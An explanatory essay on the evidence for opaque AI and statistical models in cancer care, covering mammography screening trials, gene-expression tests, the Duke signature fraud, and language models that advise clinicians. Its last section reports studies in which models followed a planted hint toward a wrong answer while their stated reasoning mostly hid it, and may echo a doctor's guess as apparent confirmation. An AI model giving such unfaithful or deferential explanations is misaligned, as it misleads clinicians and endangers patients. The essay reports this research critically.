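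A 2007 study compared 43 facilities in three states, using 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. At the seven facilities that installed image-reading software, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms changed little, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9 to 91.4 percent, and no change in sensitivity.

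Lehman's study of 625,625 digital mammograms, which The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported in 2015, answered two possible objections to the earlier findings: that the radiologists were new to the software and that they mostly worked with film. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it, specificity was about 91.5 percent either way, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it missed more cancers when they used it, although that estimate was imprecise. In a commentary on the study, Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software.

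This history is a reason for caution about the newer software, because the older kind had also done well in a large trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using the software with two readers without it, among 31,057 women, and the two methods found almost the same number of cancers. The results may not conflict, because the trial used the software to replace a second reader, while US clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, gave it to their only reader. Only about one mammogram in 180 in the 2007 study came from a woman with cancer, so nearly all the software's marks must have been false. A radiologist who learns to dismiss these marks will also dismiss some true ones.

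### From a mammogram to a score

Engineers told the older programs largely what to look for, such as specks of calcium. A convolutional neural network learns this from labelled images. Its basic operation takes a small patch of the image, multiplies the brightness xᵢ of each pixel by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and replaces any negative total with zero:

h = max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

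The network slides one set of weights across the whole image to map where a small pattern occurs. It repeats this with many sets of weights, then applies the same operation to the resulting maps, so later layers respond to increasingly complex combinations of patterns. The last layer combines the results into one number, which after training tends to be high for images with cancer and low for the rest.

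*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German product Vara. Its developers built it using more than 2 million images, labelled from radiologists' reports and biopsies. They counted an image as normal only if the woman's next screening confirmed it. The software scores each of a woman's images, including any earlier ones it has, and combines the scores into a single number between 0 and 1. The company then used past German mammograms to choose cut-offs, so that about 60 percent of examinations would count as normal and 1.5 percent as highly suspicious.

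Other products use a scale from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a test of one such system on 1,254 known cancers. The system gave a score of 10 to 92.7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 40 percent of the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. It gave a score of 1 to 26 women with cancer. These systems can highlight the part of the breast that raised the score, but the radiologist still doesn't know why that area raised it.

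### The MASAI trial

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a neural network made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. One radiologist read the examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

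*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result, the interval cancers over two years.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
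|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software did 44 percent less reading and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29 percent. They recalled 83 more women, so the extra recalls added very few false alarms, unlike those at the seven US facilities that installed computer-aided detection. Sensitivity was higher at all ages and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, it was 71.1 percent with the software and 60 percent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

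The investigators chose interval cancers as the main outcome because finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and screening that catches dangerous tumours earlier should result in fewer interval cancers. Their rate was 12 percent lower with the software, and several accounts of the trial describe this as an established reduction. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls it a clinically relevant improvement.

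This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20 percent. The ratio of the new method's interval cancer rate to the old one's was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The software met the non-inferiority criterion because 1.18 is below 1.20. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval is not entirely below 1.

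The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, a difference of 11. If the two methods were equally good, the difference would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13, so a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. A real reduction is still the best single guess. With the software, fewer of the interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these figures only descriptively.

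### Finding cancers that would never have mattered

Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to unnecessary surgery and perhaps radiotherapy. Nobody can tell whether a particular cancer has been overdiagnosed. The risk is greatest for in situ cancer, which has not spread beyond the duct where it began and in some women never will.

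Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 23 were in situ and 53 were invasive. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That inference is weak because harmless cancers and dangerous cancers caught early are both small and confined to the breast.

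A later fall in cancers would be better evidence. If the software brings diagnoses forward, the 76 extra cancers should be offset by an equal drop in cancers found later. A drop in interval cancers may account for 11 of them so far. The rest would have to be offset by fewer cancers at the women's next screening or later, and if they aren't, many of them were probably overdiagnosed.

The same doubt affects sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. With the software, sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5 percent. If that group had also had 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4 percent. So about two thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, whether or not finding them helped anyone.

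The MASAI trial tested only one product, at four sites in southwest Sweden. Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used only one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and recorded no data on ethnicity. It compared the software with two readers, so it can't show what the software would add in a US clinic that uses one reader.

### PRAIM and the decisions of 2026

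The German study PRAIM covers more places and more radiologists but gives weaker evidence of causation. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara, tagged examinations that it rated as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, a "safety net" then showed an alert and the suspicious area. Showing the alert only after the radiologist's judgement is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence.

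The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked some features. This put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software. After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls did not increase.

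Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000 women, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical correction. The correction is reasonable, because the bias clearly ran against the software and the result held up under several other methods. But nobody can check it the way they can check random assignment. Two of the researchers also worked for Vara. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

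The safety net gives more direct evidence that the software can help radiologists find cancer. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. They rejected the rest, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

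England is running its own trial, called EDITH, before adopting the software nationally. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026) announces that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years at 30 sites. The trial will use four AI systems that its investigators have already tested for accuracy, and will examine whether most mammograms need only one specialist. A good reason not to rely on the Swedish result is that England screens women every three years and Sweden every 18 months to two years, so a cancer missed in England has longer to grow.

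Reports from Germany differ on how widely the software is used and how far it should be relied on. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* reports that Vara received European certification in October 2025 to act as an independent second reader, and that about 40 percent of German screening centres use its software. But NDR's *UKSH* reports that few practices use AI for screening, because radiologists have to pay for it themselves. In June 2026, Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen's *KI in der Mammografie* still described the software as support for medical experts, who should not leave the reading to it. Pressure to use it will probably grow, because the committee that decides what German public insurance covers voted in October 2026 to open screening to women aged 45 to 49. Rhein-Zeitung's *Krankenkassen* reports that this would make 2.5 million more women eligible.

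### Shortcut learning

A network trained to detect a disease may learn to recognize something that merely accompanies the disease in its training images, which is called shortcut learning. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 percent of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 percent did. A network could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, and ranking the images by institution alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.86. The pneumonia network reached 0.93 on held-back images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana.

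DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a more extreme case in 2021. Several groups had trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Such networks were almost perfect on images held back from training but much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on how the patient was positioned.

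An out-of-sample test on images from the same sources can't reveal that a network relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those images too. External validation can reveal it if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts hold in many hospitals. Staff everywhere tend to use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, for example, so a network that recognises portable scanners could pass an external test without detecting any disease. They conclude that developers should have to explain what a network relies on before anyone uses it on patients, which contradicts London's view that testing is enough.

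Other tests can expose this kind of shortcut without an explanation of the model. Researchers can compare sick and healthy patients who had the same type of scan in the same department, which removes the scanner as a clue, or run a randomised trial and count the cases that doctors would otherwise have missed. In the MASAI trial, both groups of women went to the same four sites, so a network that recognised only the site or the machine could not have helped radiologists find 76 more cancers. The trial is much weaker evidence that the software would work at a clinic with different machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that when Google's mammography system ran silently at 12 English sites, its scores had shifted from those in the earlier test on 115,973 past mammograms, so the cut-off had to change. Detecting the shift required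 monitoring the scores, but not knowing why they had changed.

### What regulators accept

Neither US nor European regulators require a manufacturer to explain why a network's outputs are correct. For software that helps radiologists find and assess suspicious areas, the FDA requires a description of the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs, and test results showing that the software improves radiologists' performance. Most products reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since 2016, US law has exempted certain decision-support software from device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyses medical images never qualifies.

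In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state to assess devices. Under European guidance, manufacturers should provide evidence that the software's output is associated with the disease, that the software processes its data correctly, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. They do not have to show a causal mechanism behind the association. The EU's AI Act will add duties.

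By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. Europe has no such official list, but van Leeuwen and colleagues counted 100 certified AI products for radiology in a 2021 paper and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the review in 2025 and counted 173 products, 59 of them without peer-reviewed evidence.

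The evidence regulators see often comes from reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of old images with and without the software. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, describes one in which a commercial product raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89. It also cites a review that found AI performed better than radiologists in such studies, but only as well as them when compared with their original readings of ordinary screening mammograms. One likely reason is that radiologists reading a test set know that it contains many cancers and that no patient's care depends on their reading. Regulators approved computer-aided detection in 1998 based on similar studies.

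Regulators also have to deal with software that changes. Vara's developers updated its networks three times during PRAIM. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can make them without a new application. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent). A clinic that installs version 2.1 and follows MASAI's rule would therefore send a different set of women to a second reader than the trial did.

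## Gene and tissue tests that decide cancer treatment

Some opaque models are used after diagnosis, when a woman who has had surgery for early breast cancer must decide whether to have chemotherapy as well. Chemotherapy can kill cancer cells that have already spread, but most women who had drug treatment after surgery in the 1990s would have survived without it, and doctors could not tell which ones. Genome Biology's *Breast cancer prognosis* (2002) noted that no one really understood why some women responded well to chemotherapy and others did not.

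### Choosing 70 genes out of 25,000

A gene is active when the cell is making RNA copies of it, and a microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. In 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute used microarrays on tumours from 78 women under 55 whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Forty-four of the women stayed free of the disease for at least five years, and 34 developed metastases, which are tumours in distant parts of the body.

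The researchers had no theory of which genes would matter. They correlated each of about 25,000 gene readings with the women's outcomes and kept the 230 or so genes with the clearest association. They added these to the rule in order of rank until it stopped getting better at classifying tumours left out of the fitting, which happened at 70 genes. *BreastMark*, a later paper on mining such data, calls the method "hypothesis-free". *Hormonal Modulation of Breast Cancer Gene Expression* points out that the 70 genes do not include those for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or HER2, which doctors routinely check.

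Glas, Floore and colleagues (2006), in *Converting a breast cancer microarray signature into a high-throughput diagnostic test*, describe how the Dutch company Agendia turned the 70 genes into a commercial test called MammaPrint. They averaged each gene's activity over the 44 tumours with a good outcome and used the 70 averages as a template. A new tumour's score is its similarity to the template:

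r = Σ xᵢtᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σtᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the activity of gene i in the new tumour and tᵢ is its value in the template, both on a log scale and relative to a standard mixture of RNA from 105 tumours. The score runs from −1 to 1, and genes with a large tᵢ, positive or negative, count for more. The test classes a tumour as low risk if it scores above 0.4 and as high risk otherwise. Anyone with the gene readings could work out the score on a calculator, so the test is opaque only because nobody knows why these genes predict relapse.

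A woman whose tumour scores close to the cut-off may be classed as high or low risk. Glas and colleagues tested one such tumour 40 times. Its average score was 0.43, and six of the results were high risk.

The early evidence was weaker than it looked because 61 of the 145 patients whom Glas and colleagues used to confirm the test's accuracy had also been among the original 78. Other researchers then tried the signature on patients from five European hospitals. According to *A systems approach to clinical oncology*, it did worse there than in Amsterdam, but still better than two standard clinical rules.

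### The MINDACT trial

The MINDACT trial tested whether women with a low-risk MammaPrint result could safely skip chemotherapy. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports the results after a median follow-up of 8.7 years. Between 2007 and 2011, 112 hospitals in nine European countries enrolled 6,693 women whose cancer had reached no more than three lymph nodes. Each woman received a genomic risk rating from MammaPrint and a clinical risk rating from a modified version of Adjuvant! Online, a calculator that uses factors such as the tumour's size and grade and the number of affected lymph nodes.

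The two ratings agreed for two thirds of the women, who were to have chemotherapy if both were high and none if both were low. The investigators randomly assigned the other 2,187 women to have one rating or the other decide their treatment. The most important group was the 1,497 women at high clinical but low genomic risk, to whom doctors would normally have given chemotherapy. Of these, 749 were assigned to chemotherapy and 748 to none.

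The main outcome was distant-metastasis-free survival, the share of women alive without a distant metastasis. The investigators decided in advance that the trial would succeed if this share was clearly above 92 percent at five years among the women in this group who skipped chemotherapy. It was 95.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 93.1 to 96.6). These women do well without chemotherapy, but this result does not show whether they would do better with it.

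The random assignment provides some evidence on that second question, but the trial was too small to settle it. At five years, the women assigned to chemotherapy were ahead by 0.9 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 3.1), and by eight years the gap had grown. The rows by age in this table cover only women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer, who made up nine tenths of the group.

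| Free of distant metastasis at 8 years | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,497 women | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.7) |
| 464 women aged 50 or under | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.4) |
| 894 women over 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 (−4.0 to 4.4) |

Chemotherapy probably does help some of these women. Over the whole follow-up, 60 of those assigned to it developed a distant metastasis or died, compared with 90 of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. About one woman in seven did not follow her assignment, which tends to make any benefit look smaller. Chemotherapy also carries risks, which *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* puts at about 0.5 percent for severe heart failure and 0.5 percent for acute leukaemia. Many women would reasonably refuse the treatment at those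 odds, though some would reasonably accept it.

For women over 50, the case for skipping chemotherapy is fairly good, though the data can't rule out a loss of four percentage points. For younger women, the case is much weaker. The benefit of chemotherapy differs between the age groups by 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the difference seen in MINDACT could be due to chance. Piccart and colleagues think this is unlikely because TAILORx, a large trial of a rival 21-gene test, showed a similar pattern.

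Piccart and colleagues suspect that chemotherapy helps younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, which deprives the tumour of oestrogen. In MINDACT the benefit appeared only after about four years, whereas a benefit from killing cancer cells directly should appear sooner. Only about a fifth of the younger women had taken a drug that suppresses the ovaries. If the explanation is right, such a drug might give the same benefit with less harm, but they warn that doctors cannot yet assume this. It would therefore be very useful to know how chemotherapy helps these women, though knowing why the 70 genes predict relapse might not help at all.

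### Predicting an outcome and predicting a benefit

Oncologists call a test prognostic if it forecasts how a patient will fare, and predictive if it forecasts how much a particular treatment will help. If r₀ is a patient's risk of relapse without the treatment and r₁ is her risk with it, a prognostic test estimates r₀ and a predictive test estimates the benefit, r₀ − r₁.

A prognostic test can be enough to guide treatment. Suppose chemotherapy cuts everyone's risk by a third. A woman with a 6 percent risk gains 2 points and a woman with a 30 percent risk gains 10, so a doctor who knows each patient's risk without chemotherapy also knows who has little to gain. This works only if the treatment's relative effect is much the same for everyone. In MINDACT, younger and older women with low genomic risk did about equally well without chemotherapy (88.6 and 90.0 percent), but its estimated benefit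 was 5.0 points for the younger women and 0.2 points for the older women.

Benefit is harder to learn from data because no one can observe how the same patient would have done under the other treatment. Researchers need a trial that randomly assigns treatment among both high-scoring and low-scoring patients, so that they can compare its effect in the two groups. MINDACT could not do this properly because nearly all the women with the worst outlook were high on both ratings and so were meant to have chemotherapy. The Spanish oncologists' guideline, *SEOM clinical guidelines in early stage breast cancer (2018)*, gives MammaPrint the top grade of evidence for forecasting distant recurrence, but notes that MINDACT did not show it could predict benefit from chemotherapy.

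### Random genes predict survival too

The 70 genes include some involved in cell division, invasion and the growth of blood vessels, so the list can look like an explanation of how breast cancer kills. Many researchers have studied a process in mice or in a dish, such as the behaviour of stem cells, listed the genes that change with it, and shown that the list predicts survival in patients. From this they have concluded that the process matters in human breast cancer.

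Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested lists of genes that should have had nothing to do with cancer. One contained genes whose activity changes when people laugh after a meal, and another came from the brains of mice that other mice had bullied. Both lists predicted survival among 295 Dutch patients. The researchers then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the signatures were not significantly better than random, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90 percent of random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival.

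The reason is that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and growth affects a great many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell proliferation, the rate at which cells divide, from 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of division in healthy tissue. In the breast tumours, 58 percent of all measured genes were correlated with the index. One such gene is a poor guide to how fast a tumour is growing, but combining a hundred of them averages out much of the noise. When the researchers adjusted the data for proliferation, the signatures lost most of their power to predict survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove its link to proliferation, because so many other genes are also correlated with it.

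Venet and colleagues compare the mistake to concluding that television is good for health because people live longer in countries with more television sets. Wealth leads to both. An insurer could still sensibly use the number of television sets to estimate life expectancy in a country with no better records. For the same reason, they say their result has no bearing on whether a signature is useful in the clinic.

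In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a group defending its own signature replied that the unrelated lists predicted survival only weakly, and that a true signature should also work in other groups of patients. Working in other groups is a fair test for a new signature, but passing it doesn't make the biological argument sound. Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison in a second group of patients, and most published signatures again failed to beat the best random sets. This is to be expected, because proliferation is dangerous in every group. The problem is not universal, however. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* tested more than five million random sets on pancreatic cancer. Only 1,138 predicted survival in each of three groups of patients, and none of those did so in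 a fourth.

If most of the information in a gene signature is about proliferation, a hospital might get it more cheaply by looking at dividing cells under a microscope. Piccart and colleagues concede that for some patients, a high-quality assessment of the usual markers by an experienced pathologist could be as good as a gene signature, but they think such assessments are often unavailable. MammaPrint does add to the standard information. Among women with similar clinical risk, tumours and treatment, those at high genomic risk developed metastases or died at about twice the rate of the others.

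### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University claimed they could predict which drug would help which cancer patient. They used a standard panel of human cancer cells grown in laboratories, whose responses to every chemotherapy drug in use were already public. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cells, found the genes that differed most between them, and fitted a model that used those genes to classify patients' tumours. *Discover* magazine named this one of the year's top genetics stories. By 2009 a trial was using these models to choose drugs for patients with advanced lung cancer.

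In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce the Duke results. Several groups at their workplace, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had hoped to use the method. The Duke papers did not fully describe the analysis, so Baggerly and Coombes had to infer the steps from raw data and published charts.

They found elementary mistakes. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team had tested the signature on samples from 122 leukaemia patients and reported 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The original study of those patients had found 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that the labels had been swapped. If doctors followed a signature with swapped labels, they would give the drug to the patients it is least likely to help. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three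 times. The team published two corrections, but neither removed the problems. The labels were also reversed for pemetrexed, one of the two drugs to which the lung cancer trial assigned patients.

For the other drug, cisplatin, the published gene list had slipped by one row in a spreadsheet, so nearly every gene named was the neighbour of the one the software had chosen. Shifting the list back explained 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were genes involved in repairing DNA, which the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe the signature. The mechanism was plausible, but the software had not selected these genes, so they played no part in the model. The microarrays used could not have measured two of them.

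Duke closed the trials in 2010, and a US government inquiry later found that Potti had included false data in his papers. The case complicates London's defence of opaque models, because the signatures had reportedly passed tests on independent patients. Baggerly and Coombes tried to replicate the best of those results, for the drug cyclophosphamide, and got an AUROC of 0.35 instead of the published 0.94. They also point out that a doctor using a single marker often knows whether a high value is bad and may notice a reversed label, whereas a doctor using a 50-gene signature has to trust the people who assembled it. This is a good argument for letting outsiders rerun the analysis. An explanation would have helped less, because the Duke team had already supplied a convincing one.

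### ArteraAI and prostate biopsies

Some men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer also take drugs that block testosterone for several months. This hormone therapy reduces the risk of metastasis on average, but it causes hot flushes, loss of libido and other side effects, and many men would do as well without it. The US company Artera sells a test to help decide whether a man should have the therapy. Its neural network analyses scans of the biopsy slides that a pathologist examines and combines the results with clinical facts such as the man's age. Unlike MammaPrint's score, the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow.

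Prostate cancer usually grows slowly, so a new trial might take 15 years to produce results. The developers used slides kept from finished trials, whose patients' outcomes were already known. Spratt and colleagues, some of whom worked for Artera, reported the main result in 2023. They developed the model on data from four trials and tested it on a fifth, which had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. The model classified 543 men as likely to benefit from hormone therapy. Among them, the therapy cut the rate of distant metastasis by 66 percent (confidence interval 37 to 81). Among the other 1,051, the rate was 8 percent lower with the therapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

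Because random assignment had put men with both test results in both treatment groups, this is evidence that the test predicts benefit, which MINDACT could not provide for MammaPrint. A difference this large between the two effects would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The evidence still comes from one old trial, whose patients joined between 1994 and 2001 and had lower doses of radiation than men receive now. The data are also consistent with a 41 percent reduction among the men who would skip the drugs if the model were followed. Spratt and colleagues applied their test to men whose treatment had ended long before, whereas MINDACT used its test to decide what treatment women received.

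The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American oncologists follow, has included the test in its prostate cancer guideline since 2024. Regulators differ on what Artera may claim. The FDA (2025) authorised the software, called ArteraAI Prostate, to estimate a man's ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. Its order requires external validation but, as with mammography software, no explanation of the outputs. The order covers only prognosis and does not mention predicting benefit from hormone therapy. The trade article *ArteraAI Prostate software secures FDA De Novo authorisation*, in Medical Device Developments, nevertheless described the authorised tool as predicting both prognosis and benefit from hormone therapy.

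In the European Union, the test's certification does cover predicting whether a man is likely to benefit from short-term hormone therapy, according to Artera. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that American doctors can order a version that the company sells separately as a laboratory-developed test, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, generally without FDA authorisation. In May 2026 Artera (2026) announced that the FDA had also cleared ArteraAI Breast, which sorts patients with early hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer by risk. Most of the women in MINDACT had this type of cancer, so doctors may soon have to choose between a gene test and a slide-reading network for the same patient.

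## Language models that advise clinicians

Unlike the models in the earlier sections, which return a score or a class, a language model returns advice in sentences, usually with reasons, so it can look like an opaque model that explains itself. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), published by the US company OpenAI, describes a case at a clinic run by Penda Health, a company in Kenya. A clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. Software running OpenAI's language model GPT-4o returned a message that the results indicated anaemia and that the diagnosis left it out. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The clinician could check this advice against the blood results without knowing how the model had produced it.

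### From a patient's notes to advice

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the network on a vast body of writing, then adjust it so that it tends to produce answers people rate as helpful. In a clinic, the software starts with instructions, the patient's notes and perhaps some local treatment guidelines, and the text it adds is the advice.

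When a language model gives reasons for its answer, they are part of the same generated text. Reasons that come after the answer can't have influenced it, and the model is producing the sort of justification that usually follows such an answer. Developers often have the model write out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought, because this tends to make the answers more accurate. The reasoning can then affect the answer, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones. But the answer also depends directly on the patient's notes, so the written reasoning may contribute a great deal or nothing. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

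OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a company survey in which three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the previous three months. For professionals, OpenAI announced a hospital product in January 2026 and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians in April, meant for tasks such as documentation and medical research. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that the hospital product now connects to Epic's record software. None of these sources measures how often doctors take a model's advice on diagnosis or treatment. The popularity of note-taking tools is not a good guide to this either, because a doctor can check a drafted note against the consultation that has just ended but has no such check on a suggested diagnosis.

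### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its stated reasons led to its answer by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

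Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3 percent of cases. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time but shared only about 9 percent of their stated concepts. A doctor who consults two models that agree should therefore not assume that they agree for the same reasons.

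The reasons may still be true despite these low percentages. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised blood marker of heart damage. A good doctor would diagnose a heart attack from any two of these findings, so removing one would not change the diagnosis, yet all three are real reasons for it. Overlapping clues may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox, that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often (40 percent) than right ones (21 percent). Easy questions contain several clues that point to the same answer, and models usually get them right. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters.

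Some of the changed answers may also be noise. When Bolla and colleagues had each question reworded without changing its medical content, the answer changed about 22 percent of the time, averaged over the six models. Deleting one of the stated reasons changed the answer about as often. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causal, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", were inferred by the model. Neither appears by name in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed.

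Experiments with hints give clearer evidence, because the researchers know what they added. When Afolabi and colleagues ended a question with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half the time, though Claude followed it as often as the other models did. A line that says an option is correct is a very strong hint, and developers may have trained the models to follow it. Still, a doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may be giving a weaker hint of the same kind. The model may then repeat the doctor's guess with a new medical argument, which would look like independent confirmation. In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*,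 Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that fluent outputs can amplify false premises.

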